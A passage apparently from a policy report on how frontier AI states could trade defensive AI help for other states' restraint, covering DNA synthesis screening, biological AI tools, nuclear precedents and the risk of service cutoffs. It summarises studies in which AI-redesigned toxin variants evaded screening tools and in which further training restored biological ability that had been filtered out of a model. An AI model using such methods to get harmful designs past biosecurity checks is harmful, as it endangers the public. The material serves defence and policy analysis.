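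SecureDNA only has to check whether two codes match, so it exposes much less of the recipient's private information than a hosted cyber model, which has to read the pump software. Its weakness is that a DNA company cut off from the service would have to stop shipping or ship unchecked orders. A restraining state could require its companies to use the hosted service and keep the Common Mechanism installed as a fallback. Using both would also reduce the risk that every company has the same gap because they all rely on one database.

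### A flaw in the screening tools

Most screening depends on how closely a DNA order resembles a known hazard. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to test whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that they no longer resembled known hazards but might still work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. In an early test, nearly all the variants of one toxin passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

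Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. They found that the existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team had produced about 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins. The tools flagged nearly all of the proteins in their original form. *Science*'s news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reports that one tool missed more than 75% of the redesigned ones.

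Developers then updated the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97% across several tools after the update. That average covers only the variants that scored as more likely to work on computational measures. The 75% miss rate is the worst result for a single tool, so comparing 25% detection with 97% overstates how much the update improved screening as a whole.

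Nobody made the proteins, so the study can't show how many of them would have been harmful. A later laboratory test used harmless proteins and suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite that test and report a harder computer test of their own. Two of the four repaired tools handled the harder test without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. Scores still varied, ranging from about 0.5 to 0.8 in one demanding version of the test, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A state choosing a screening tool would want to see such results before signing a contract.

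Real attempts to order dangerous proteins are extremely rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried, according to Science News. Almost every alarm therefore concerns a legitimate researcher or a mistake, and a restraining state would need trained people as well as the software to review them. *January 2026 AI Bio* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that experts favoured several layers of defence, including controls on AI models, screening, monitoring and preparation for when prevention fails.

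The repair was also a defensive result that was shared. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the team worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only after the companies had widely adopted the updates. Publishing earlier would have helped attackers, as with a zero-day in software. A state that forgoes frontier development but has its own DNA companies should therefore ask to be among the first told.

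The most sensitive data and code from the study are available only through IBBIS. Researchers apply with their name, institution and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Under the rules, IBBIS can also release material once the risk has fallen, and other organisations can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme.

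This arrangement is a useful precedent for sharing between states. A third party in Switzerland holds the material, and no government has to renew the budget each year. But applicants have no right to access, and the committee judges individual researchers, which is easier than judging a government. The endowment pays for storing and distributing data from past studies, while a state that forgoes frontier development would also need a steady supply of new defensive work.

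### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Anyone can already download the weights of many biological models, so there is no decision to make about whether to transfer them. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study they cite, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

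A developer can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, which it released with public weights in February 2025. Evo 2 learned patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. In their own tests, the model performed poorly on those viruses and was little better than chance at predicting how changes would affect the proteins of human viruses.

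The exclusion proved less effective when other researchers tested it. In October 2025, Boyi Wei and colleagues reported that further training could quickly restore some of the missing ability, and that the model contained some relevant information despite the exclusion. The results differed between tasks, and predicting something about a virus on a computer falls far short of being able to make one. Still, a frontier state can't assume that a recipient with the weights won't restore the missing ability.

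The exclusion also hinders defence, because vaccine researchers need to understand the same viruses. But it did preserve some medical uses. *A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk*, by Hassan, Anžel and colleagues, mentions the first viable AI-designed genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors have used natural bacteriophages to treat antibiotic-resistant infections, and a model trained without human viruses could still help with that.

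The best evidence on filtering text comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data with and without documents about sensitive biology. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

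The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on harmless text didn't weaken the filtering's protection either, although it quickly undid another safeguard that the researchers had added after training. A restraining state could therefore teach a filtered model its own language without accidentally removing the protection.

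A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes with a question, and no combination of safeguards in the study held against every attack. The researchers tested small models and measured their knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results don't show how well filtering would work in a frontier model, which might piece together some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

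O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and a government could easily continue for longer. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle, since the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense could stop a small group, but a state with its own pathogen laboratories may already have the data.

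Filtering could also allow a compromise between a hosted service and a model transfer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, in a separate database open only to trusted users. They are discussing hosted models, but a frontier state could instead hand over a filtered model and keep the database on its own computers. If the two states later quarrelled, the restraining state's hospitals would lose access to the database but keep the general model.

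### What novices managed with AI

The danger from a model's biological knowledge depends on whether it helps people in a real laboratory. In written tests, the help looks large. Asia Times reports a study by Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio in which people with little training answered biosecurity-related questions four times as accurately with language models. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at working out what had gone wrong in virology experiments.

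Practical work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance, using safe materials, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

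The AI group did better in some parts of the work, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference could be due to chance. AI users also got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

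The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, and novices with only four hours of training in using them. Stronger models or more experienced users might do better, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

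The result is even weaker evidence about what a government could do, because a state laboratory employs experts who can recognise a wrong answer. But it does matter for defence. If AI couldn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, a state that forgoes frontier development couldn't rely on a hosted model to replace the trained staff its public-health institute lacks. Experienced trainers from the frontier state might help more.

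### Access for foreign institutes

Proposals for biological AI tools include access tiers similar to those for cyber models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework in which access to a tool depends on the tool's risk. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello published the framework in January 2026 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology programme. *Tiered Access* also discusses a policy paper in *Science* on governing biological data. Some developers already restrict access to their tools. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins.

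No frontier state is publicly known to have opened such a tier to foreign public-health institutes in return for restraint. A state that did would face the same problem as OpenAI with its government customers, since an institute can pass what it learns to a weapons programme. Checking is harder than in the nuclear field because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection agency. A frontier state would have to negotiate its own arrangements for visits and records, or limit foreign institutes to tools that would do little harm if misused.

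### Which biological tools can be kept apart from attack

As in cyber defence, some biological tools seem easier to separate from attack than others. Tools for detection, screening and help with production seem safer than those for design or for predicting a pathogen's traits.

| Task | What an attacker could gain from the tool | Separable from attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting outbreaks in health data | Knowledge of what the system monitors | Mostly |
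| Comparing DNA orders with known hazards | A list of hazards, if he can read it | Mostly |
| Help with vaccine production | Skill in growing biological material | Partly |
| Designing countermeasures | A tool that may also design harmful proteins | Poorly |
| Predicting a pathogen's traits | Knowledge of what would make it more dangerous | Poorly |

The division holds best for outbreak detection. A model that looks for unusual numbers of fevers in hospital records needs no knowledge of how to make a pathogen, and a restraining state could run it at home without sending patients' records abroad. The division is less clear for inventing new detectors. Designed proteins can capture pathogens for tests to detect and can also block viruses, according to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, but the models used to design them could also help to create new toxins. A frontier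 state could give away the finished detector and keep the model that designed it.

AI that helps produce vaccines could also help produce weapons. Hong and colleagues chose the tasks in their trial to cover laboratory skills that matter for making a virus, and medical researchers use the same skills every day. Factories can also serve both purposes. Iraq admitted in the 1990s that it had used an animal vaccine plant in its biological weapons programme. A tool that schedules deliveries or checks vials for cracks would give an attacker very little help, but a general assistant that solves problems in growing viruses would be hard to limit to vaccines.

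Trait prediction is the hardest of these defences to separate from offensive use. Health agencies want to know which changes could let a virus spread faster or escape a vaccine, so that they can update the vaccine in time, but an attacker would want the same answer. The frontier state could make the predictions itself and send partners only the recommended vaccine, much as it could send a patch without the exploit. Partners would then have to trust a recommendation they couldn't fully check.

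Screening is fairly separable from harmful design today because it mostly compares orders with known hazards, but that may change. Wittmann and colleagues expect today's screening tools to fail if design models become able to make working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones. They call for new tools that predict what a sequence does, but say none is ready for use. A tool that could reliably tell a dangerous protein from a harmless one would contain much more information about what makes proteins dangerous than a list of known hazards does, and anyone with its weights could use that information to guide a design.

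A frontier state would therefore have reason to keep such a tool on a hosted service that tells a DNA company only whether to ship an order or hold it for review. The service would probably have to read the orders, so the company would lose some of the privacy that SecureDNA's encryption gives it. The restraining state could limit that loss by having its companies send only the orders that the Common Mechanism can't resolve locally.

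## Which form of sharing keeps both sides to the bargain

No court can make a state keep its promise not to build frontier AI, or make a frontier state go on helping it. Each side will keep its word only while it expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. The form of the help affects how much the recipient would lose by cheating and how easily the provider could stop helping.

### A deal between a leader and a laggard

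In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a race between two states, one of which knows more about AI than the other. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. Most discoveries bring a modest benefit, but one will be a transformative AI, and nobody knows which. That discovery ends the race, with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state. At the end of a round, the leader can give the laggard some of its knowledge.

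Under the deal they study, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. If the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without having to do the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

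Whether both sides accept the bargain depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. In one worked case, both accept if it is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader refuses at every gap because it has less to fear. In other cases, the laggard is so far behind that it gives up without being offered anything, or the leader shares with a distant laggard just to prevent its accidents.

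Most states that might forgo frontier development are far behind. If the model is roughly right, a frontier state has little reason to offer them anything in return for not racing, though it may have other reasons to protect them.

Sharing can also speed up a rival. A laggard that breaks the deal after receiving ten discoveries is better placed in the race than if it had received none. It might also do research in secret while the discoveries keep arriving. Stafford and Trager find that this sometimes benefits the laggard, and a leader who expects it in those cases won't share at all. The laggard doesn't benefit if, for example, transformative AI is many rounds away or accidents are harmful enough.

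Cash avoids this problem, but a laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year. Eventually it can't threaten to race, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal, or races while it still can. Cash deals fail this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. In some other cases, only cash works. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and keep racing.

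Stafford and Trager mention, but don't model separately, another way to reward the laggard without teaching it how the technology works, which is to let it use the technology through a programming interface. Hosted cyber models and patches also help the recipient without teaching it much about building frontier AI, so they are safer to give than model weights. But after ten years of relying on them, the recipient may have nobody left who could train a frontier model, and the provider could then stop helping at little risk to itself.

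### What civilian nuclear help bought

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known exchange of this kind. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several were close enough to building a bomb that their objections mattered. The final text of 1968 also obliges members to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology.

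Stafford and Trager read this as a bargain like the one in their model. They acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango disagrees, because the United States hadn't committed to helping the states that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out. The two readings are partly compatible, since a promise of help can persuade states to sign even if the state making it would have helped some of them anyway.

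It is less clear whether the help reduced the spread of weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he emphasises help that accumulates and is followed by an international crisis.

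In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) counted power reactors instead of agreements. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for the rest. Once he accounted for wealth and industrial capacity, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Countries with a running reactor had a slightly lower chance than those without, 0.17% compared with 0.25%. These percentages are based on very few cases, about four for the 0.51% and one for the 0.17%, and Miller accepts that his tests have limited statistical power.

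Both findings could be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. They may have gained trained scientists without coming to depend on foreign fuel, and Miller argues that this dependence is part of what restrains a country. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme in 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under similar pressure, and Sweden's growing reliance on American technology helped dissuade it from starting one in earnest.

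Miller calls these easy cases, since all three countries were friendly with Washington and fuel was only one of their concerns. France chose reactors that could make weapons plutonium without outside supplies, and built the bomb. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions, but Washington waived them when it had other priorities.

*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) adds that most major nuclear suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear test in 1974, and that the offer of technology then persuaded states to join. A frontier state that now shares defensive AI without conditions could also add them later, but it would need the other suppliers to do the same.

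### Help that keeps coming and help that stays

Reactor fuel is a flow because it arrives in instalments that the supplier can stop. A trained physicist is a stock because the country keeps her skills whatever happens to the agreement. Patches, indicators and hosted access are mostly flows, while a transferred model is mostly a stock, though it becomes outdated over time.

Ongoing sharing, such as a hosted service, gives the provider a way to respond to cheating. If inspectors find that the recipient state has begun a forbidden training run, the provider can stop the service that day. It can't do much about a model it handed over two years ago, except refuse to send the next one.

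The difference also matters if a state leaves openly. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal, and North Korea used it. According to Ford in the *Fletcher Forum*, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections at the time, accepted in 2020 that nobody could deny members that right but argued that other states could discourage them from using it. A provider of results or hosted services can threaten to cut them off, but a provider of model weights has no equally obvious step.

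But a provider that can stop the service to punish cheating can also threaten to stop it over a trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations. Making the service harder to stop protects honest recipients from such threats, but it also protects cheaters from punishment unless someone independent can tell which recipients are cheating.

A continuing flow of help may also make cheating easier to notice. Miller found that American intelligence underestimated a country's weapons programme 15% of the time when the country also had power reactors, and 52% of the time when it didn't. He thinks regular trade and inspections gave outsiders more to observe. A hosted cyber service would probably help less, because its logs would record the CERT's questions about pump software but wouldn't reveal whether another ministry was secretly training a model. Inspectors would still have to look at chips and data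 centres.

### What the risk of a cutoff costs

Suppose a hosted service is worth 10 a year to a restraining state, starting now, and the state values each year at 0.9 of the year before. If the service never stops, it is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. Now suppose that each year there is a chance q that the service ends for good. Its value V is this year's 10 plus the discounted value of the service if it survives:

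V = 10 + 0.9(1 − q)V, so V = 10/(1 − 0.9(1 − q))

With a 20% yearly risk, V is 10/0.28, or about 36. The risk removes almost two thirds of the value, even though the service works perfectly in most years.

If the state values its own frontier programme at 50, it accepts the bargain only if V is at least 50. That requires 0.9(1 − q) to be at least 0.8, so q can be at most about 11%.

A copy of the model in escrow would soften the loss. Suppose the copy is worth 5 in the first year after a cutoff and half as much each year after that. Its value at the time of release is

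E = 5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 9.1

and the bargain as a whole is worth

V = (10 + 0.9qE)/(1 − 0.9(1 − q))

At a 20% risk, this raises V from about 36 to about 42, still below 50. The highest risk the state would accept rises from 11% to about 14%. A copy that ages this fast protects the state only a little, and reducing the risk itself would help more.

Escrow strengthens the deal only if the copy goes to a state that has been wrongly cut off, and not to one that cheats. If a state could cheat and still get the copy, cheating would be worth 50 + 9.1. The highest risk at which the state keeps to the bargain would fall to about 9%, lower than with no escrow.

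The formulas assume that a cutoff is permanent, but the June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models lasted less than three weeks. If each cutoff lasted one year and the service then returned, a 20% risk would leave the service worth 82. The formulas also treat the risk and the value of the service as constant, though both may jump during a war or diplomatic crisis. They leave out what the frontier state gains from restraint and what it loses in reputation by breaking its word.

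The most important omission is that the state's alternative, a programme of its own, may lose value over time. Suppose that after some years of restraint the state has lost its best researchers, and its own programme would be worth only 20. It would then accept a yearly cutoff risk of up to 44%. The frontier state could treat it much worse than at the start without driving it away, just as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model stops compensating a laggard who can no longer race. A restraining state therefore has reason to keep engineers who can run and adapt models, and computers for them to use, even if the hosted service is cheaper. The frontier state will want to limit this, because the same engineers could help restart a frontier programme.

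### Three recipients

| Form | Help to attackers | Recipient's independence | Who controls updates | Who can cut it off, and what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, patches and vaccine designs | Low once public, higher if shared early | High, but the sender chooses what to work on | The sender issues them and the recipient decides when to use them | The sender; old patches still work, old indicators expire |
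| Hosted service that returns only patches | Moderate, since a patch reveals the flaw | Low, because the provider reads the code and withholds the proof | The provider | The provider or its government; earlier patches remain |
| Full hosted service for vetted users | High if the recipient is hostile, but the provider can block requests | Moderate; the recipient chooses targets and the provider may see them | The provider | The provider or its government; earlier findings remain |
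| Jointly run service with split keys | Similar to a full hosted service | Moderate to high, depending on the other keyholders | The joint operator, if developers keep supplying models | Enough keyholders acting together; developers can stop new versions only |
| Model transfer | Highest for a strong model, and irreversible | High, if the recipient has chips and staff | The recipient, though it needs the provider for new versions | Nobody, unless the copy has a lock |

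No row is best in every column, so a sensible agreement would combine several, and the right combination depends on the recipient.

**An ally with a strong CERT**, such as Poland, can test patches itself and find flaws whose repair protects other countries too. Its intelligence services might keep some of those flaws secret, but they would probably gain little new ability. A good deal would give the ally full hosted access, including new models on the same day as the provider's domestic customers, if it reports confirmed flaws in common software within 30 days. The ally could examine its most sensitive code on its own computers with an open-weight model. It would also want an escrowed copy of the hosted model, because the June order made no exception for allies. Its CERT has the staff to approve or delay each update.

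**A large non-aligned state**, such as Brazil, could plausibly build a strong model of its own, so its restraint is worth more to a frontier state. It is also likely to distrust a service that Washington or Beijing can switch off, and they are unlikely to trust it with their best weights. A jointly run service with split keys suits both sides better, provided that neither camp controls enough keyholders to stop it alone. In the earlier example of five keyholders, requiring three approvals cut the risk of a wrongful cutoff from 10% a year to 0.9%. By the formula above, that would raise the service's value from about 53 to about 93.

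The package for such a state could add patches and indicators from both frontier states, and a standing licence to import enough chips to run a local model. Independent inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for a forbidden training run. The joint operator would release updates, and the state's CERT could delay them. The main weakness is that defensive help could be used for attacks, since the state may have a capable hacking unit and a quarrel with a neighbour. The keyholders could allow general research on widely used products only in projects that report their findings to the maker.

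A small state with few engineers would get little from a model's weights, and perhaps not much more from a full hosted service. It needs patches on the day they are released, people to install them, and someone to examine the programs that only it uses. It could share a regional CERT with its neighbours. The CERT would send local software to a service that returns only patches, test those patches, and decide when each country installs them. This would also keep spillover low. For biological threats, the package could include trained laboratory staff and a reserved share of vaccine production.

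A state that can't credibly threaten to build a frontier model has the least protection against a cutoff. It could ask for a multi-year budget paid in advance and for training that teaches its own people to do the work. They would keep those skills after a cutoff, and the skills would do little to help the state build frontier AI. Negotiating jointly with its neighbours would also help, because the provider would lose more goodwill by cutting off ten states at once than by cutting off one.

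### Whether defensive help can buy restraint

A frontier state may give the help whether or not the recipient forgoes frontier development, in which case it gets nothing in return. Ukraine and several EU countries already have access to hosted cyber models without promising to forgo anything, and any state can download a fairly strong model for free. Nuclear suppliers often had motives other than preventing proliferation. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found very little support for the idea that norms and non-proliferation explained which states they helped.

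This objection is convincing for public patches and basic indicators, and a frontier state shouldn't try to sell them. It is weaker for things that are scarce or that no state receives today, such as a guaranteed place in the queue for computing power during a worldwide attack, engineers who stay for five years, or a treaty promise that nobody will stop the service without an independent ruling. A state that has read about the June order might value that promise more than the model.

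Protection may be too small a reward to persuade some states to give up frontier AI. In the example, a perfectly reliable service is worth 100, so a state that values its own programme at 150 will refuse whatever the cutoff risk. A government that expects frontier AI to decide its economic or military future may value its programme that highly. But the relevant value is that of the programme the state could actually build, which may be quite low if it would spend billions and still end up well behind the leaders.

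For the states in between, defensive AI would have to be one part of a larger offer. The nuclear bargain also included security guarantees, as Stafford and Trager note. Cleary argues in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that American power can help convince countries of what they gain from their whole relationship with Washington and what they would lose if it broke down. A larger offer makes restraint more attractive, but it also gives the provider more to threaten to withdraw. Candidates will remember that Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and others, and that Russia later invaded it.

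A harder problem is that withholding defence can hurt the provider. If a frontier state stops sending patches to a country that cheats, criminals can take over that country's machines and use them to attack other countries, including the provider. In an epidemic, leaving a neighbour without vaccines would be worse still. The recipient knows this, so it may not believe a threat to cut off help. The waivers for India and Pakistan show that a supplier can lift a penalty even after imposing it.

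The provider can make its threat more believable by limiting it to help it can withhold without much harm to itself. Every state, including one that has broken its promise, could still receive public patches, warnings about attacks in progress, DNA screening tools, and vaccines during an outbreak. A state that broke its promise would instead lose things such as access to the newest hosted model, general research on common software, and new versions for the escrow deposit. It would be less safe than before, and some attacks might still spread from its networks, but far fewer than if the provider had also stopped the patches.

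The penalties could also grow in steps, starting with a delay in receiving new models and ending with the loss of hosted access. A provider is more likely to carry out a small penalty than a drastic one, and a wrongly accused recipient would lose less while inspectors looked into the case. But a state close to finishing a frontier model might accept the early penalties and finish the model anyway. For that kind of violation, the agreement would have to allow the provider to cut off hosted access immediately.
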